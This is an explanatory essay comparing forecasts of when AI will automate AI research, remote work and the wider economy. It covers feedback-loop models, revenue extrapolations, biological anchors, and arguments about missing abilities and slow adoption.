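AI researchers have to train models and compare them to learn which training method works best, and this takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went on work other than final training runs. Ege Erdil is among those who reject the idea of a software-only explosion.

Under the labour and compute formula, doubling AI labour with the same number of chips would raise total research effort by only 46%. An *r* of 1 for total effort would then act like an *r* of 0.55, and progress would slow down. Software could keep accelerating only if *r* for total effort were above about 1.8.

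*AI 2027* replies that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently. They could design smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. Better software can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If an improvement halves the compute needed to train a given model, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. Compute for experiments would then grow along with *A*, and *r* would return to 1.

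But the most useful experiments may have to be run on models close in size to the largest ones, which keep getting bigger. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute grows with training compute. They also report that an attempt to measure how well extra labour can replace compute was inconclusive. Companies could find out by giving research teams different amounts of labour and compute, though the paper notes this would be expensive.

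The objection is stronger against a runaway loop than against a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Companies are still buying chips, and the total stock has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so forecasts for the next twelve months don't have to assume that compute stays fixed. METR also tentatively found that Anthropic would not face a shortage over that period.

### Steps that AI can't speed up

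The parts of research that AI can't speed up limit the gain from the parts it can. Cunningham and colleagues describe the same problem within software. Suppose two processes each use half the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training 1.8 times as efficient overall. Making it a hundred times as efficient would raise the overall gain only to 1.98, and no improvement to that process alone could raise the gain above 2.

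The result would be a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates and then slows once AI has used up the improvements it can make. Some improvements have natural limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. METR's data could fit the early part of such a spurt, because Anthropic's acceleration is clearest on well-specified tasks.

A superhuman AI researcher would, by definition, do every part of the research at least as well as people, so the research would no longer have to wait for human work. Forecasters disagree about how long the last human steps will take to automate. It might take months if AI's research taste improves as quickly as its coding has, or many years if AI learns taste mainly from slow, ambiguous feedback.

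Even then, some work has to happen in sequence. A company must finish training one model before that model can help design the next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report by the economist Phil Trammell arguing that limits on doing work in parallel could delay an explosion after AI has automated research. In August, the AI Futures Project added the time needed to retrain models to its forecasting model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post on the blog technologik, argues that such bottlenecks are structural and don't disappear when model development speeds up.

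Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve AI software, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could become excellent at optimising training programs without learning to run a hospital department or win a court case. If so, a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 might not lead to AI that automates all white-collar work before 2028. The November forecast partly allows for this by predicting the first in 2027 but giving the second at most a 65% chance by the end of that year.

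### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

AI software research has faced diminishing returns, since companies have needed rapidly growing staff and compute to keep progress steady. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI would have to help to overcome these diminishing returns without any growth in human labour or compute. They call the result self-sustaining acceleration.

With *r* at 1, each doubling of software efficiency has to at least double research effort for the loop to sustain itself. A doubling adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score, so effort has to rise by about 15% with each point. The paper estimates from engineers' reported speed-ups that effort has risen by only about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would increase research effort by about half, and the loop would fade without outside help.

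The 9% figure is an average over a period in which AI's help was growing, and the paper says the return has been increasing. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of its authors, describe the calibration as "very loose" in a research note for METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical. He calculated in September that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the paper's figures imply only about 1.7 times.

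Both estimates came before METR's November report, which suggests that AI's help has grown but doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold. The threshold concerns how much *more* each further improvement speeds up research, so a large acceleration at one moment isn't enough. Lifland and colleagues filtered their model using figures of 1.2 times for May and 1.7 times for November, which give a rough idea of the change. The industry gains about 14 ECI points a year, or seven in six months, and research effort would have had to almost triple over those six months to meet the threshold.

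The overall pace rose by only 42%, but research effort must have grown by more, because training compute also contributes to progress and extra effort brings diminishing returns. If software accounts for half of normal progress, and doubling its pace takes four times the effort, then effort almost tripled. If returns diminish less steeply, effort grew by much less. Anthropic's scores may also have risen by more than seven points, which would raise the threshold. The new data therefore make the paper's conclusion less certain but do not overturn it.

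The answer matters most for what happens after AI takes over the research. Because staff and compute are still growing, a company could build a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 or 2028 even if the feedback loop would fade without that growth. Progress from there to superintelligence would then depend much more on new chips.

### How much rests on one redacted report

The November forecasts rely heavily on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that METR's report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who finds the report alarming, agreed that the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

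According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR considered other causes and concluded that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't judge how well METR ruled these explanations out.

The methods in the November forecast are less independent than they seem. Nearly all of them use METR's estimate, Anthropic's staff surveys or Anthropic's automation index, so they share any errors in those sources. They also describe only one company, and the forecast has no separate row for OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks, which Naam found had improved slowly between June and October.

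Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, makes the opposite objection, that the report shouldn't have surprised anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and he thinks forecasters who revised their dates sharply in November had ignored this. He still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without any slowdown. His forecast seems better supported than the report's, because it allows more for the possibility that METR's estimate is too high and that research taste will improve more slowly than coding.

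## Forecasts from revenue, economic history and computing power

Some forecasting methods start from what customers pay for AI, how earlier technologies developed, or how much computing power it would take to match the human brain, rather than from models of AI research inside a few companies. These methods have mostly produced medium timelines. In April 2025, Ege Erdil used several of them to argue for a median of about 2045 for the full automation of remote work. AI revenue has since grown faster than his reasoning implied, which brings his date forward to about 2040 if his other assumptions hold.

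### Erdil's case for 2045

People who expect AGI soon often argue that AI has improved so much in five years that little can be left to do. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) replies that this argument extends a trend without specifying which one. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, and nobody knows how impressive a system must be before it can do all remote work. Extending the trend in workers' share of American income would put full automation a century or more away.

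Erdil considers revenue the most reliable trend to extend. Todd, who expects much earlier dates, also prefers revenue to any benchmark because it is the hardest to game. A company can train a model to do well on a test, but customers keep paying only if they find the model useful. Erdil uses the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, which publishes quarterly accounts and sells to large technology companies as well as AI developers. Chip sales are a less direct measure than AI companies' own revenue because they partly reflect the demand buyers expect in future.

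Erdil then estimates how much AI would earn if it did all remote work. Workers receive about 60% of American output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States makes up about a quarter of the world economy, so the global figure would be about $30 trillion if other countries had the same share of such jobs. Their share is smaller, so Erdil lowers the estimate to $20 trillion.

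If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 it had grown almost linearly, adding about $20 billion to its yearly rate each quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years. Erdil thinks the first estimate is too short and the second much too long. Under linear growth, the percentage growth rate halves each time revenue doubles, but he expects it to fall by about 30%. His median estimate is 20 years, and he gives a 30% chance that AI will automate all remote work within ten.

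Erdil's main precedent is the internet. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, and then growth slowed tenfold. By his count, inflation-adjusted revenue has doubled at most twice since 2000. The precedent shows that very fast growth can end suddenly, but it gives less support to a steady decline of 30% per doubling, because internet revenue doubled about ten times before growth slowed.

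### How much the slowdown matters

By the end of October 2026, Anthropic was earning at a rate of $81 billion a year, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. Eight doublings would raise that rate to about $21 trillion a year, just above Erdil's threshold.

Suppose revenue starts out tripling every year, so that the first doubling takes 0.63 years. If the growth rate then falls by a fraction *f* after each doubling, every doubling takes *q* = 1/(1 − *f*) times as long as the one before. The time for eight doublings is

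0.63 × (1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *q*⁷) years.

| Fall in growth rate after each doubling | Time for the eighth doubling | Time for all eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 years | 5 years |
| 10% | 1.3 years | 7.5 years |
| 20% | 3 years | 12.5 years |
| 30% | 7.7 years | 24 years |
| 50% (a straight line) | 81 years | 161 years |

Erdil's conclusion that timelines are multi-decade needs a fairly steep slowdown, and his choice of 30% is mostly a judgement. He writes that the exact figure affects the date but not the conclusion, because any slowdown would make timelines that long. In the table, however, eight doublings take less than eight years with a 10% fall. Even from his own starting point in 2025, when constant growth implied about one doubling a year, they would take only 12 years.

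Even if full automation comes late, large changes could also come before it. In the 30% case, revenue passes $5 trillion after 11 years, and the last two doublings take another 13 years. By the late 2030s, AI revenue would be a quarter of Erdil's estimate for all remote work.

### Revenue since Erdil's forecast

Anthropic had to publish its accounts in autumn 2026 when it prepared to list on the stock market. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, so revenue grew about ninefold and then twelvefold. An outside auditor has to check the annual accounts in such a filing, but usually not the quarterly ones.

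ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) adds figures for the third quarter and the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting the published totals from one another gives the following quarterly series.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | |
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% |
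| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, emphasizes the drop in growth from 144% to 47%. But 47% is almost exactly the pace of late 2025, so the first half of 2026 looks more like a burst than the normal rate. October's growth fits this reading, since Anthropic's yearly revenue rate rose by $10 billion that month, or about 14%, which would compound to 48% over a quarter.

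Price cuts and discounts explain a little of the slowdown. Anthropic told investors that these had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52%. When competition pushes prices down, revenue growth understates the growth in AI use. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points instead to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', and expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

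OpenAI grew at nearly the same rate. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports that revenue rose nearly 50% from the previous quarter and was almost three times as high as a year earlier. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion* reports that the annualized figure was about $20 billion lower than OpenAI had previously indicated. This correction matters little for a long-range forecast, because at the current pace revenue would grow from $50 billion to $70 billion in less than three months.

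In spring 2026, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a yearly rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep up its pace once it had little market share left to take from OpenAI. On these results, Anthropic and OpenAI were both growing at a rate of nearly fivefold a year by the third quarter. Growth had slowed from its early 2026 rate to about that of 2025.

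Revenue has grown much faster than Erdil's slowdown would have implied. Starting from 3.2-fold growth in 2024, a 30% cut in the growth rate per doubling implies growth of 2.8-fold in 2025 and twofold in 2026. Revenue actually grew 4.7-fold in 2025, and the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026 was between five and six times its level a year earlier. This is an indirect test, because Erdil applied his slowdown to Nvidia's sales. The two companies also calculate revenue differently, so adding their figures gives only a rough total.

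Erdil's method can also be rerun from the new figures. At the end of September 2026, the two companies' combined revenue was running at about $120 billion a year, 7.4 doublings short of $20 trillion. If growth starts at threefold a year and falls by 30% with each doubling, revenue reaches the threshold around the end of 2045, almost exactly Erdil's original date. If growth starts at the actual rate of nearly fivefold and slows in the same way, revenue reaches it in 2040. If growth stayed at nearly fivefold, revenue would reach it in early 2030.

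The early-2030 date is hard to believe, because $20 trillion is nearly a fifth of world output by Erdil's figures, and AI companies would have to reach that level in little more than three years. Reuters, in a report on the listing carried by Prothom Alo, attributes Anthropic's growth particularly to Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Software alone can't provide $20 trillion, so revenue can keep growing at this pace only if AI becomes as useful in many other occupations as it is in programming. Some slowdown seems likely, but growth has shown no sign of slowing in the past two years.

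### Short dates from the same yardstick

The AI Futures Project also extrapolates revenue, but the resulting dates for an automated coder are close to those from its other methods, such as Kokotajlo's estimate of May 2028. It relates the leading AI developer's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. The project estimates that the index is now rising by 15 points a year, so revenue would grow tenfold a year if this relationship held.

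Tying revenue to capability has an advantage over extrapolating revenue through time, because the project can revise its capability forecast if data-centre construction slows or AI speeds up research, and its revenue forecast will follow. But a company can also earn more without improving its models, by giving customers a larger share of its chips or raising its profit margin. Partly for such reasons, the authors assumed in August that growth would slow to between five- and sevenfold a year. Anthropic's growth in the third quarter was just below that range.

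The project's dates are early mainly because its milestone is much closer than Erdil's. The project has to guess how much the leading company will be earning when the automated coder arrives. The table below starts from Anthropic's $81 billion in October 2026 and compares an illustrative $1 trillion with Erdil's $20 trillion.

| Growth at the start | Fall in growth rate per doubling | $1 trillion | $20 trillion |
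|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold a year | None | March 2028 | November 2029 |
| Sixfold a year | 30% | April 2029 | 2041 |
| Threefold a year | None | February 2029 | November 2031 |
| Threefold a year | 30% | October 2030 | 2050 |

With sixfold growth, Erdil's slowdown delays the nearer threshold by about a year and the farther one by more than eleven years. So someone could accept his view of how industries grow and still expect an automated coder before 2030. The remaining disagreement is about whether automated coding would quickly lead to everything else.

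Kokotajlo was struck that revenue, coding speed-ups and time horizons all gave nearly the same date for the automated coder, and became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model uses the same projection of computing power and software progress for all three. The authors also had to choose the thresholds and growth rates. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but concede that they may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

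### Feedback through the whole economy

Erdil expects a long wait between automated coding and full automation because he doubts the software-only feedback loop. He argues that AI research needs computing power to run experiments, and that a researcher's job is full of messy details that descriptions of coding and reasoning leave out. He therefore doubts that AI research will be much easier to automate than remote work in general. If he is right, AI won't take over its own development years before it can do other office jobs.

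He also thinks forecasters misunderstand software efficiency. They usually assume an improvement reduces the cost of training every model by the same proportion. In his view, the most important improvements work only on very large models. If so, a company short of chips couldn't discover them through small experiments, and would gain little from them anyway.

He calls these arguments "not very strong" and says a software-only explosion would be about as likely as not if they failed. Overall, he gives a 10% chance that before 2035 AI algorithms will improve ten times as fast as they did in 2025, for at least a few months, while the world's stock of computing power no more than doubles.

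METR's estimate for Anthropic is far below that standard. It is that the pace about doubled, at a time when companies were adding chips quickly. But Erdil also expected no substantial acceleration until AI had automated much of the economy. If METR is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, he was wrong about that, and his timeline should be somewhat shorter.

Erdil does expect feedback through the whole economy. As AI does more kinds of work, total output rises, and companies can reinvest the extra output in chip factories, power stations and data centres. The added computing power and real-world data then make AI better, so it can take over more work. Erdil thinks this could eventually produce explosive growth. However, the feedback begins only after AI has automated a large part of the economy, which is too late to speed up the automation of remote work by much.

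### Computing power and the price of AI labour

The $20 trillion threshold is based on the assumption that AI will earn about as much as the people it replaces. Erdil defends this by arguing that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as human brains use for the same work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at multi-step online research. He explains this pattern with Moravec's paradox, the observation that the tasks evolution has made easy for people are the hardest for computers. The last tasks that AI learns should therefore be the ones on which it has the smallest advantage.

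This argument gives him a second way of arriving at 2045. He assumes that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10^21, equivalent to four million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the usual rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, in 20 years they will be able to perform about 10^26 operations a second, around ten times as many as all human brains combined. Both the spending and the figure for the brain are very uncertain. If brains needed ten times less computing power than he assumes, the same chips could match ten times as many brains.

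Erdil's best evidence that AI labour wouldn't be cheap was that AI companies earned little from each chip. In early 2025 the industry took in about $10,000 a year for every H100 (then a standard Nvidia chip) or equivalent, which is roughly world output per person. Revenue per chip had not risen since the release of ChatGPT, although the models had become much better. He expected no dramatic increase before AI had automated the whole economy.

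Anthropic's accounts suggest that this is changing. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while its spending on computing was nearly four times as high, so revenue per dollar of computing more than tripled. That ratio fell in the third quarter, when Anthropic had to buy expensive capacity at short notice. These figures cover only one company and measure dollars instead of chips.

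Todd also estimates that one H100 can run about ten AI workers with the abilities of GPT-5, and that AI can do a one-hour coding task for 30 cents when a person would charge $30. If AI did all remote work at one hundredth of human wages, it would earn $200 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI together already earn more than half of that, yet AI does nowhere near half of all remote work. This is probably both because the saving is much smaller in most jobs and because people buy far more work when it becomes cheap.

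A less extreme price still changes the date a great deal. If AI did all remote work for a tenth of what people charge, and customers bought the same amount of it, the threshold would be $2 trillion instead of $20 trillion. Even if growth started at only threefold a year and fell by 30% per doubling, the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI would reach $2 trillion in mid-2031. Erdil's date depends as much on the price of AI labour as on revenue growth, and he has much less evidence about the price.

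### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra had already used the brain to forecast AI in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. She compared it with the computing power needed to train a model, whereas Erdil looks at the power needed to run one. She asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of the time, and when somebody would be able to pay for it.

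Her estimates of the computation, which she called biological anchors, ranged from about 10^24 to about 10^41 operations. The low estimate assumed that training AI would be as efficient as raising a person. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second performs 10^24 in about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds. The high estimate was her figure for all the operations performed by nervous systems in evolutionary history. She gave most of her probability to anchors in between, which assumed a neural network about as powerful as a brain and varied in how much experience it needed to learn. She then projected chip prices, improvements in algorithms and growth in budgets, and got a median of about 2050.

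Leading AI companies have since trained models with more than 10^24 operations, and those models have not transformed the economy, so the lowest anchor was too low for the methods they used. But she was too cautious about algorithmic progress. She assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. If software efficiency has instead tripled every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, six years of progress have reduced the requirement by a factor of more than 700, compared with about five under her assumption. That difference of about two powers of ten matters a lot for the middle anchors but very little for the evolution anchor.

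In 2022 Cotra shortened her median forecast to about 2040 and raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, partly because she decided that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to count as transformative. She later forecast a 10% chance of near-full automation of AI research during 2026 alone, which suggests that her timeline has shortened further. Few forecasters now start from her anchors, because they use measurements of AI's work instead of guesses about how much computation transformative AI would need.

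### Priors from other research goals

Tom Davidson's 2021 report, also for Open Philanthropy, deliberately ignored how close AI seemed to be. It asked what someone should believe who knew only that researchers had been trying to build AGI since 1956 and had not succeeded. Davidson adapted a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in *N*, then after *n* years of failure

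chance of success within the next *m* years = *m* / (*n* + *N* − 1 + *m*).

Every failure lowers the chance slightly, because it suggests that the problem is hard. Davidson chose *N* by looking at how often other ambitious research goals had succeeded and how often technologies with very large effects had appeared. With his central value of 300 and 70 years of failure by the end of 2026, the formula gives a 2.6% chance of AGI within ten years. An *N* of 100 gives 5.6%, and an *N* of 1,000 gives 0.9%.

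Counting calendar years gives 1960, when very few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026. Davidson therefore also measured attempts to develop AGI by growth in research effort and computing power, which raised the estimate. Overall, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%.

Such a number is only a starting point. Raising it from 2.6% to 50% takes evidence about 37 times as likely if AGI will arrive within ten years as if it won't. AI that writes most of the code at a leading company might be evidence that strong, but only if such AI would be very unlikely in a world where AGI was still decades away. Erdil forecasts such a world, in which AI is excellent at coding long before it can do everything else.

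Davidson has since worked on models of AI-driven research, one of which now forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. His earlier report arrived at 8% using almost none of the evidence about AI that the newer model uses, so the two forecasts don't contradict each other.

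## Arguments from missing abilities and slow adoption

Other people besides Erdil expect a long wait after AI masters coding. Some think today's systems lack an essential human ability, such as learning from experience, so AGI is far away. Others think companies and institutions need decades to reorganise around any new technology, so the economy will change slowly however capable AI becomes. A person can accept either claim and reject the other, and the two claims delay different milestones.

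### Who thinks something is missing

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. His standard for an AI agent was an employee or intern that someone would hire (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He thought agents fell short of it because they were not intelligent enough, used computers poorly and couldn't keep learning. According to Fortune (2025), he considered his timeline five to ten times as pessimistic as many public predictions.

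His opinion of agents soon changed. Wiblin recounts that Karpathy called them "slop" that October and, two months later, "alien tools" that were shaking up his profession. Ma (2026) reports in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* that Karpathy had reached that point by March 2026. In an October 2026 post, covered in Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, he wrote that a few people with the most advanced systems could do years of expert work in weeks, while most professionals saw "only a modest uplift". The post gives no new date for AGI, and his original decade ends in 2035. His reversal is a reason to treat such dates as uncertain, but it was mainly about coding, and his standard for an employee covers much more.

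Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Karpathy, considers learning on the job the most important missing ability. A new employee becomes useful over months by making mistakes, getting feedback and discovering how the company works, whereas an AI model starts each job with the same knowledge. In a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to handle taxes from start to finish, and that by 2032 it would learn office work on the job as easily as people do.

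Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, notes that AI companies pay suppliers to build practice environments that teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argues that this would make little sense if AI that learned like a person were close, because such AI could pick up those skills at work. He expected AGI within a decade or two.

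Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want to replace language models altogether. Sutton has called them a "dead end". NDTV's *AI Is Already "Smarter" Than Humans In Some Ways* (2026) lists LeCun among those who dismiss the concept of AGI. François Chollet criticizes how models represent ideas. He thinks people build ideas from a few simple parts that they can recombine to deal with something new.

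| Critic | What is missing | Proposed remedy | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | Several skills of a good employee, including continual learning | Years of further work on agents | About 2035, stated in 2025 |
| Patel | Learning on the job | Models that learn from their work and pool what they learn | 2032 for office work; AGI between about 2035 and 2045 |
| LeCun | An understanding of how the world responds to actions | AI that learns a model of the world and plans with it | At least ten years and probably much more, stated in 2024 |
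| Sutton | Learning from its own experience | Reinforcement learning that never stops | 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030, stated in 2024 |
| Chollet | Efficient learning of unfamiliar skills | AI that writes small programs to represent new ideas | The argument implies no particular date |

These critics agree that language models fall short, but they disagree about what should come next. LeCun and Sutton have largely competing research programmes, and both could be wrong. Sutton said people should aim for 2030 while knowing they would probably fail, so his date is closer to a goal than a forecast.

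History doesn't show how long it would take to replace language models. They went from early versions in 2018 to today's reasoning models in about seven years. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, dates from 1970, but its power wasn't obvious until the image-recognition system AlexNet in 2012. The next method may not exist yet, or researchers may have been developing it unnoticed for years. If language models are a dead end, forecasts should cover a wide range of dates, including some chance of AGI in the early 2030s.

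### Whether the gaps are closing

Hassabis accepts much of this list of missing abilities, so he and Patel disagree mainly about how long the gaps will take to close.

Learning from experience is the hardest gap to measure. Tom's Guide notes that models do not automatically update their underlying knowledge when they encounter something new. Developers work around this by having a model keep notes or giving it a long record of earlier work to read. A reader of the newsletter Interconnects cites AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's view that training a model and using it are parts of one continuous process. If so, better notes and longer records might gradually become the ability Patel is waiting for.

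Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, is more doubtful. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he says that researchers in continual learning mostly try to stop models from forgetting old facts and skills when they learn new ones. People also improve the way they think about a problem while they work on it, which is why they are more efficient when they return to it after a night's sleep. He sees little research on giving AI that ability.

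METR's time horizons provide indirect evidence of progress. An AI system can't finish a week-long task without keeping track of what it has tried and decided, so memory within a task has probably improved. But each METR task is self-contained, so the results don't show whether AI would do its twentieth project for a company better than its first. A direct test would give AI an ordinary office job for six months, with no engineers retraining it by hand, and compare its improvement with a new employee's. If it improved as much, Patel would lose his main reason for forecasting 2032 rather than an earlier date. The same trial could test durable memory by asking the AI in month six to explain and build on decisions from month one.

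Reliability has better measurements. Narayanan's team argues that a single accuracy score doesn't show whether an AI agent's failures are predictable, which is what an employer most needs to know. Suppose a company has 1,000 invoices, 100 each of ten kinds, and an agent gets 70% of them right. If it always succeeds on seven kinds and always fails on three, the company can automate 700 invoices and give the rest to staff. If it instead has a 30% chance of failing on any invoice, someone has to check all 1,000.

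The team therefore measured whether agents give consistent results, handle small changes in their environment, detect their own failures, and avoid irreversible ones, such as deleting a company's main database. It tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply over that period, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. This fits the low success rates that OpenAI and Google report on their researchers' everyday tasks.

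Even this slow trend could lead to a date before the 2040s. If an agent's reliability score were 80% in mid-2026 and rose ten points every two years, it would reach 99% in the spring of 2030. At five points every two years, it would get there in early 2034. The last few points might be much harder to gain than the first, or a new training method might produce them all at once. Narayanan's claim would be wrong if companies could leave general-purpose agents unsupervised in high-stakes work and the agents made serious errors no more often than staff do.

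Narayanan's team has also run an experiment that bears on Chollet's claim. It gives agents a few thousand dollars and a research question that other researchers have studied but not yet published on, so the agents can't find the answer online. Those researchers then judge the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first two cases the agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and AI companies have released stronger models since. Narayanan wrote in September that agents might soon overcome these limits in creativity and judgement. Chollet would be wrong about language models if they could regularly produce new ideas that experts valued and master unfamiliar problems from as few examples as people need.

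AI also lacks physical skill, but AGI as most forecasters define it requires only cognitive work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, points out that language models could answer PhD-level science questions when no robot could reliably assemble furniture, as Moravec's paradox predicts. The gap may be closing, since METR's comparison of time horizons across fields, including robotics, found similar growth rates in most of them. A robot that could do ordinary repairs in unfamiliar homes, at about human speed and without remote control, would show that the gap had mostly closed. Until then, a lack of physical skill delays transformative AI more than AGI, since factories, power stations and laboratories all need manual work.

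### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will change the economy slowly. They call AI "normal", but they expect it to matter as much as the industrial revolution. They think it will spread as electricity did, with the largest effects arriving decades after the invention.

Their original essay distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a site where academics review legal scholarship, gives a legal example. Creating a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool from it is innovation, and getting most law firms to use the tool is diffusion. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, in which organisations rebuild themselves around the technology.

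In software, models learned to write code, and companies turned that ability into coding agents. Programmers first let the agents write code with little supervision, then learned to supervise them closely. The adaptation stage might give each team software made for its own needs and move much of the work from software companies to the businesses that use the programs. Narayanan says that this stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software.

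His main precedent is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through gears and belts. Owners gained little when they first replaced that engine with an electric power source. The large gains came once they put power wherever they needed it, rearranged the building around an assembly line, and changed how they hired and trained workers. The process took about 40 years.

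Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect safety-critical fields to adopt AI most slowly, decades behind what it can technically do. One reason, which Cotra and Narayanan discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, is that developers of self-driving cars or travel-booking agents have to try them in real conditions to discover how they fail. This takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Regulation adds further delay, and Narayanan thinks many of the rules exist for good reason.

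He expects economically transformative AI to take "a couple of decades", which would put it in the mid-2040s. He doesn't think it requires any ability that today's models lack, because organisations could gradually put these models to use even if AI stopped improving.

Patel disagrees. In 2025 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that large companies had not rebuilt their work around AI because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of language models, not because their managers were cautious. If he is right, much of the delay would end once AI could learn a job. Electric motors needed redesigned factories, but AI that learned like a new employee could work in an existing office. If Narayanan is right, the office would still have to reorganise around the AI. Both arguments point to slow change, but they don't simply reinforce each other, because Patel attributes to missing abilities much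 of the delay that Narayanan attributes to institutions.

### Much more code, few more releases

Software is the best place to compare these explanations, because programmers adopted AI early and face few regulatory barriers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar ones who hadn't. Autocomplete tools led developers to save 40% more code changes. The total increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. Yet releases, the finished versions that users receive, rose by only about 30%.

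Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, contrast the 30% with an eightfold increase in lines of code. According to Quartz (2026), however, the eightfold increase came with interactive tools, for which releases rose by only 20%. Using the 20% figure instead slightly strengthens their point.

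Their explanation is that writing code was never most of the job. Earlier studies found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. Engineers also have to decide what to build, check the result and take responsibility for it, all of which requires understanding the system.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula with two inputs, this implies

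releases = (*w* × *C*^(−3) + (1 − *w*) × *H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

where *C* is coding, *H* is the remaining human work, and *w* is the weight on coding. All three quantities other than *w* start at 1. If coding rises 2.8-fold, *H* stays the same and releases rise by 30%, then *w* is about 0.57. With that value, even unlimited free coding would raise releases by only 33%. Nearly all the possible gain from faster coding has already happened, and any large further gain has to come from *H*.

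The formula can't predict whether AI will take over that remaining work. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI can relieve later bottlenecks too, as long as they don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. AGI could by definition do nearly all of the deciding and checking. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people could still choose to keep humans accountable through law and professional norms. Whether they do will depend as much on politics and competition as on technology, and companies that could safely drop the human checks would have a strong reason to lobby against such rules.

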